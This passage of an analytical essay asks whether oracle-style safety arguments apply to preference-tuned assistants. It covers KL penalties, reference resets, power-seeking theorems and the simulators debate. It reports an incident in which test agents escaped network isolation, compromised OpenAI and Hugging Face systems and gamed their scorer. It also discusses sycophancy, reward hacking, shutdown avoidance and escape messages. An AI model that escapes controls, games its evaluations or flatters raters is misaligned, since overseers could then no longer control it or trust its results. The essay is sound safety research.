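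In other tests, removing the penalty made results worse. *APO* (2025), which is unrelated to the preference-tuning method of the same name, trained a model that handles images and text. Without a penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning later deteriorated as it moved away from the reference model. It also did worse on general benchmarks throughout. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), removing the penalty made a translation model's outputs much shorter and less informative. Penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 gave the best quality, and 0.02 and 0.05 were slightly too strong.

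These studies measure forgetting and answer quality, not manipulation. But they show that a near-zero penalty is now a common choice, and the formula for the best penalized policy is a poor guide to how far a model trained that way has moved. That distance depends more on how long the model was trained and which answers it happened to sample.

### Resetting the reference model

A penalty for distance from a reference model also restrains a policy less if developers keep changing the reference. According to *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), developers who repeat RLHF often use the model that starts each round as the reference for that round. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 periods.

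Suppose that every round uses the same reward and reaches its best policy. Each round then tilts the previous round's policy by exp(r/β), so after i rounds

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,i\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for a single round with a coefficient of β/i, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Ten rounds at 0.5 therefore have the same optimum as one round at 0.05.

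For example, if a manipulative answer has a base probability of one in a million and scores one point higher than every other answer, each round at β = 0.5 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4.

| Round | Probability of the manipulative answer | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.02 |
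| 6 | 14% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 55% | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.30 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.009 | 13.8 |

Each round moves the policy by less than half a nat. The ten readings add up to only about 1 nat, but KL divergences between successive policies don't sum to the divergence between the first and the last. A fixed budget of 1 nat from the original model would have kept the manipulative answer below 10%. A developer who measures divergence only from the current reference would see small numbers throughout, and the smallest of the later readings would come when the manipulative answer is nearly certain.

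In practice, training rounds rarely converge, and the early ones would need a great many samples to find the answer at all. DeepSeek's 26 periods at a coefficient of 0.001 would correspond to a coefficient of about 0.00004 if each period had converged, but 400 steps per period are probably too few for that.

Resetting the reference can still improve results. *Gradient Regularization* compares resetting with a schedule that keeps the first reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in round i. Resetting worked better, although the two methods have the same theoretical optimum. The paper attributes this to the penalty, which kept the policy in each new round close to a region where the reward model was still accurate. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference and the optimizer's stored state when validation scores drop or divergence suddenly rises, and reports that this restores stable training.

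Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns of "reference drift", in which the task reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but divergence keeps climbing and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001 and a fixed reference if the aim is to preserve the base model's abilities.

Bai and colleagues, and Llama 2's developers, avoided this kind of drift by starting again from an earlier model in each round. That doesn't remove every link between rounds, since Llama 2's later versions learned from answers that earlier versions had written. (Fresh comparisons also improve the reward model, as Wolf and colleagues found.)

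### Preference rewards and task rewards in one assistant

Reinforcement learning on tasks now often follows preference tuning or runs alongside it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning models trained on demonstrations, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and reports that the last stage helps more after DPO than directly after the demonstrations. The OLMo 2 recipe has two stages of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards after DPO. If the penalty in such a stage measures distance from the stage's starting model, it doesn't count how far preference tuning had already moved the policy.

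DeepSeek-R1's second stage combines rule-based rewards for reasoning questions with two learned reward models for general questions, one scoring helpfulness and the other safety. A further reward discourages the model from switching languages in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its language models, so the preferences it learned are partly that model's rather than people's. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit them.

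Such an assistant has therefore been optimized both for approval, briefly, and for passing checks, possibly for much longer. Training on checks can also reward the wrong thing. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. Nobody has established how far habits learned this way carry over into ordinary conversation.

### What closed laboratories disclose

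Anthropic and OpenAI published the two oldest recipes in the table, but neither appears to have published a KL coefficient, a number of reinforcement-learning steps or a measured divergence for its current assistants. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't report how far the update moved the model. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to improve. That would explain why the users' ratings outweighed the other rewards, but outsiders can't check his guess without the training data.

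Open recipes show what is feasible and what developers who publish usually do. They are weak evidence about the most widely used assistants, whose makers could be training for much longer or with much stronger safeguards.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main participant was a highly capable internal research model and the models were running under reduced safeguards.

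OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents took part in unsanctioned communication. Within four hours, agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats an earlier account, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

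This is much closer to the classical worry than flattery is, because the agents worked on the process that produced their score instead of on the task. But they could run code and act on other computers, so they were not oracles. They were also being evaluated, and an evaluation score doesn't normally change a model's parameters, so the behavior may have been a habit from earlier training on scored tasks.

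The incident doesn't show that stronger optimization caused the behavior. The agents were unusually capable, had reduced safeguards, could communicate with each other and had been assigned to hack. Any of these could have mattered as much as the amount of training, which OpenAI has not disclosed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behavior had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident, and that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accordingly includes changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as to network security.

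According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, long after the behavior first appeared. METR has since called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. To isolate the effect of optimization, investigators would need to test the same model at several points in its training, with the same task and safeguards.

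## What can an argument about optimal policies say about trained ones?

The escape model describes one invented oracle, but similar theorems cover agents in general. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Two later papers extend this result to agents that are not optimal under their training reward. If those extensions covered a preference-tuned assistant, the classical arguments would not need the optimality assumption.

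### Why most goals favor keeping options open

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and a rule for where each action leads. A reward function R gives every state a number. The power of a state s is the reward per step that an optimal agent could collect after leaving it, averaged over many possible reward functions:

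$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the total reward under an optimal policy, and γ (between 0 and 1) discounts later rewards. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

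A simplified game of Pac-Man shows why most goals favor survival. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four. Swapping death's value with either fruit's turns any goal that favors death into one that favors survival. "Most goals" in the theorems means a majority of such rearrangements.

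The proofs require a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. The main theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. They also acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random.

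An assistant trained like InstructGPT doesn't fit this setting well. Its episode ends with the reply, so no reply leaves it with more ways to earn reward than another. The theorem applies narrowly if each token counts as an action and ending the text counts as a dead end. Most rewards over finished texts would then favor writing something over stopping at once, but the power involved is only the freedom to keep writing. By the same counting argument, most rearrangements of a reward over strings would give the highest reward to gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. But a reward model is not a random rearrangement, and tuning starts from a model of text that people wrote.

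*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies another limit. In many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so a general tendency to seek power doesn't help predict which one it will choose. This is probably true of the choice between a frank and a flattering reply to a business plan. According to the paper, the tendency should be more predictive where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For an oracle, the closest equivalent is a chance to send a message that gets it released.

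### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property. Their decision-maker takes a setting θ, such as a list of rewards, and picks an outcome. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if rearranging any setting that makes it favor A can make it favor B. If n different rearrangements always do this, and they never produce the same setting twice, then among all the rearrangements of any θ

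$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(A \mid \theta') > p(B \mid \theta')\}$$

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The inequality holds for an optimal agent and also for one that minimizes its reward, one that accepts any outcome above a threshold, and one that draws a few outcomes at random and keeps the best. The result comes from the number of options, so the agent doesn't have to be good at choosing among them.

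One of their cases, the "Boltzmann-rational" agent, closely resembles the best policy under a KL penalty. It picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is a temperature. This is the tilted policy with β = T and a base model that assigns every outcome the same probability. A real base model assigns different probabilities to different outcomes, and swapping two answers' rewards does not swap those probabilities, so the proof no longer works.

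For example, suppose one plain answer and two manipulative ones receive the rewards 2, 1 and 0, in each of the six possible orders. The table shows how many of these orders make the best penalized policy give a manipulative answer more often than the plain one.

| Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers equally likely | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Each manipulative answer one in a million | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

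By the crossover rule, a manipulative answer's reward must exceed the plain one's by about 13.8β for it to overtake the plain answer. At β = 0.5 none of these rewards is large enough, while at β = 0.05 the base model no longer affects the count. A KL penalty can therefore remove the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe, and weakening the penalty brings it back. Their result for best-of-k sampling also assumes that the agent draws its k options uniformly. With the second base model in the table, 100 samples would include a manipulative answer only about 0.02% of the time.

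Retargetability also depends on exploration. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which begins in a room full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave that room. Rewards in other rooms therefore could not influence the policy it learned, so DQN is not retargetable toward the rest of the game. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores far better, probably is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that reinforcement learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve. An assistant's training has the same limit as DQN's, because rewards can influence the assistant only through the replies that appear during training.

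They also list situations in which their results are less worrying, including one where the system is retargetable over its immediate actions but not over final outcomes. Preference tuning on single replies is close to this case. Developers can change the reward to make an assistant terser or kinder, but if the score depends only on the text, they can't reward the assistant for bringing about a particular state of the world.

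One of their conjectures is that if a training procedure converges to a policy that tends to seek power, the tendency will appear after some finite number of steps. They don't estimate that number, which a developer who plans to stop after 400 steps would need to know.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that may have learned a goal different from its training reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with its training, meaning its behavior in training was optimal for either goal.

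Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or continue. Suppose its goal gives shutdown a reward of 5 and some unfamiliar room a reward of 2, and it accepts shutdown. Swapping the two rewards produces another goal that fits the training data equally well, because the agent saw neither state in training. The room now gives a reward of 5 on every visit, while shutdown gives 2 only once, so an agent that cares enough about later rewards will avoid shutdown. If there are n such rooms that the agent can keep revisiting, then at least n of every n + 1 compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine rooms.

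The argument makes six simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and that goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, and the discount factor is high. The new situation is so different that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training.

This proof still assumes optimality, but for the learned goal rather than the training reward. The agent must act optimally for that goal both during training and in the new situation. An assistant that gives many different replies to the same question can't literally satisfy this, because under a reward without a KL term, all those replies would have to be equally optimal. The assistant also has no shutdown action if it can only write text.

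The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the least plausible one for an assistant. It treats the rewards of unfamiliar states as unrelated to those of familiar ones, much like the independence assumption behind Marklund and colleagues' information bound. A tuned language model applies patterns of behavior from familiar questions to new ones, and most of those patterns come from pretraining. Its behavior in a new situation could still be bad, but we can't find the probability of that by counting the compatible goals.

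*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training may favor dangerous goals. A policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. The high reward it earned would reinforce those goals, and it might seek power more openly once training ended. Good behavior during training could also keep its measured KL divergence low. But this argument concerns policies that have human-level general intelligence and already hold such goals. A short run of preference tuning on single replies gives little reason to expect such a policy, although longer training on difficult tasks might.

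### Reward as reinforcement

Turner himself has criticized the step from rewards to goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and that this does not make reward the network's goal. Suppose a person rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the processing the robot does along the way, which is about trash and cans. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers the reward, its training has not reinforced pressing buttons.

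The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that training need not produce such agents even though it selects for high reward, because evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If reward always comes from reaching a red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as it does for getting reward.

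He thinks theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy don't save the argument, because they require the agent to explore everything. A person who has never tried cocaine doesn't cross the world to get it, however rewarding it would be. Under the earlier update rule, even an enormous reward has almost no effect in such a case, because it is multiplied by a probability that is practically zero.

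A note from 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as PPO, so it doesn't cover systems that search for high reward when they act. Best-of-n sampling is a simple search of this kind. It picks the reply with the highest reward from the n it draws, even if the language model itself doesn't aim for reward.

Turner also admits in the essay that he had not analyzed pretrained language models. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning would know nothing about reward. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training could reinforce reasoning about reward. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

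Turner's argument is strong against predictions that an assistant will tamper with its reward or seek it in unfamiliar settings. It is much weaker against the prediction that an assistant will please its raters, since an assistant can flatter people because flattery earned reward in the past, even if it doesn't value reward. An optimal policy in the escape model would also output e whatever its motives, because that conclusion depends only on its total reward.

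### Are tuned models still mostly imitators?

According to *Janus Simulators*, early writers on AI safety compared designs such as oracles in the 2010s. In September 2022, a writer known as Janus argued that language models fit none of these designs. On this view, a model like GPT produces whatever text its training makes likely, and the "assistant" is one character among many. A chat assistant can still count as an oracle, but if it mostly imitates, its reward is a poor basis for predicting what it writes.

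*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. They disagree about comparing language models to an alien actress, who might play kind humans convincingly without resembling them. They continue their argument in comments on LessWrong.

Simplicia argues that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that tuning then makes small adjustments, with the KL penalty keeping the model close to a known baseline. GPT-4 can explain how someone might threaten or bribe a rater, because people write about such things, yet it doesn't threaten or bribe its own raters, which would require a large divergence from the pretrained policy. She also cites a summarization model whose human ratings rose and then fell as researchers weakened the KL penalty. She accepts that tuning on ratings will produce some sycophancy, but considers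 this far less frightening than spontaneous threats.

Doomimir replies that nobody has shown why it should be reassuring that the policy moves "only a little". Raters make predictable mistakes, and a model trained on the whole internet is well equipped to learn them. Threats and bribes are bad tactics for a system that obviously can't carry them out. Better tactics include repeating a falsehood that raters believe, adding detailed citations that nobody will check, and recommending whatever looks good in the short term. These failures would be hard to notice because the people judging the finished assistant often make the same mistakes as the raters. He adds that customers want systems that act on their requests, so developers will keep pushing models away from pure prediction.

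Simplicia and Doomimir are each partly right, but about different kinds of answers. If the base model would bribe a rater once in a billion replies, making bribery certain takes 20.7 nats of KL divergence. If it repeats a popular falsehood 30% of the time, making that certain takes 1.2 nats. The penalty restrains a tuned model more when the base model rarely gave the answer, and many of the answers that exploit raters are not rare. Imitation is therefore a good reason to doubt that light tuning will produce exotic manipulation, but not to expect accurate answers.

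### Is a design that survives the optimum safe with anything less?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case argument for the optimality assumption holds for a fixed list of safe answers, but it can fail when safety depends on what the reward favors.

Suppose the highest-scoring reply in the business-plan example is an unusually good and honest critique instead of manipulation, still with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 3. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives this critique, so the design passes the worst-case test. But the base model flatters the user 30% of the time, and the optimal policy at β = 0.2 does so 83.5% of the time, so moderate optimization produces more flattery here than either no optimization or the maximum.

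The guarantee extends to policies close to the optimum if harm lowers the reward enough, by the same reasoning as the bound on π(e) in the escape model. If every harmful answer earns at least 0.5 less than the best answer, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the maximum expected reward gives harmful answers at most 20% of the time. Once the shortfall reaches 0.5, the bound is 100% and no longer limits harmful answers. A lightly tuned assistant may well fall that far short, in which case any assurance must come from the base model or from restrictions on its answers.

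In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner advises people to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize, because he doesn't expect training to produce a maximizer. That seems too strong as general advice, because developers may keep training against the same reward model or use it in a best-of-n search, and outsiders rarely know how much of either they have done. Showing that the optimal policy would be bad gives developers a good reason to limit further optimization, though the policies reached along the way need testing even if the optimal one would be good.

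### Four oracle conclusions under light tuning

Training makes an answer more common if the model sometimes gives it, the answer scores above the model's average, and this happens often enough for the updates to add up. The first two conditions correspond to the two factors in the earlier update rule, π(y) and r(y) − V(π). The table applies these conditions to four conclusions from the oracle literature, for an assistant that receives a short run of preference tuning on single replies.

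| Conclusion | Does the base model produce it at a findable rate? | Does the training score reward it? | Does training repeat the reward often enough? | Expected from light tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system pleases its judge | Yes | Yes, on some questions | Yes | Yes, on those questions |
| It makes predictions that fulfill themselves | Yes | No | No | Only by accident |
| It writes a message that wins its release | Probably not, if the message has to work | No | No | No |
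| It spreads a plan over many answers | Single steps, but rarely the whole plan | No | No | No |

InstructGPT's run had 256,000 replies. In a run of that size, if one prompt in 20 contained a mistake by the user and the model agreed with 30% of those mistakes, 3,840 replies would agree with a mistake. If the reward model favored agreement on 30–40% of such questions, as Shapira and colleagues found for public reward models, training would probably encourage more than a thousand of those replies.

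Preference tuning could easily produce self-fulfilling predictions, since giving a startup a 10% or a 90% chance of success is an ordinary answer. But it does not reward forecasts for coming true, because raters score them before anything happens. Raters may still prefer confident forecasts, some of which will come true because people believed them. Scoring forecasts of past events would not create an incentive for self-fulfilling predictions either, since the forecasts could not have affected those events. Developers would create that incentive if they scored live forecasts that people read and act on. Exploiting it would then take little optimization, because the base model already gives such answers.

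Stories about imprisoned machines are common, so a pretrained model can write a plea for freedom, but that doesn't mean it can write one that would persuade a particular, cautious reader. Even if the model wrote such a message during tuning, the reward model would score the text, and a person's decision to release the system would not raise that score. Release, like the rooms that DQN never reached, is an outcome the model never experiences in training. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could test ways around their controls and observe the results, which made them much better placed to find an escape than a model writing one reply to a reward model.

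**Plans over many answers.** Suppose a plan takes ten replies, and at each step the base model makes the required choice one time in ten. The base model then completes the plan one time in ten billion, and making the plan certain takes 23 nats of KL divergence. A run of 256,000 conversations would have about a 1 in 39,000 chance of including it. Scoring each reply separately also gives no credit for setting up a later one. Rewards for whole conversations would give that credit, and if partial progress also earned reward, the model could learn the plan in stages. A plan that spans separate conversations needs a reward that spans them too, such as one based on how often users come back.
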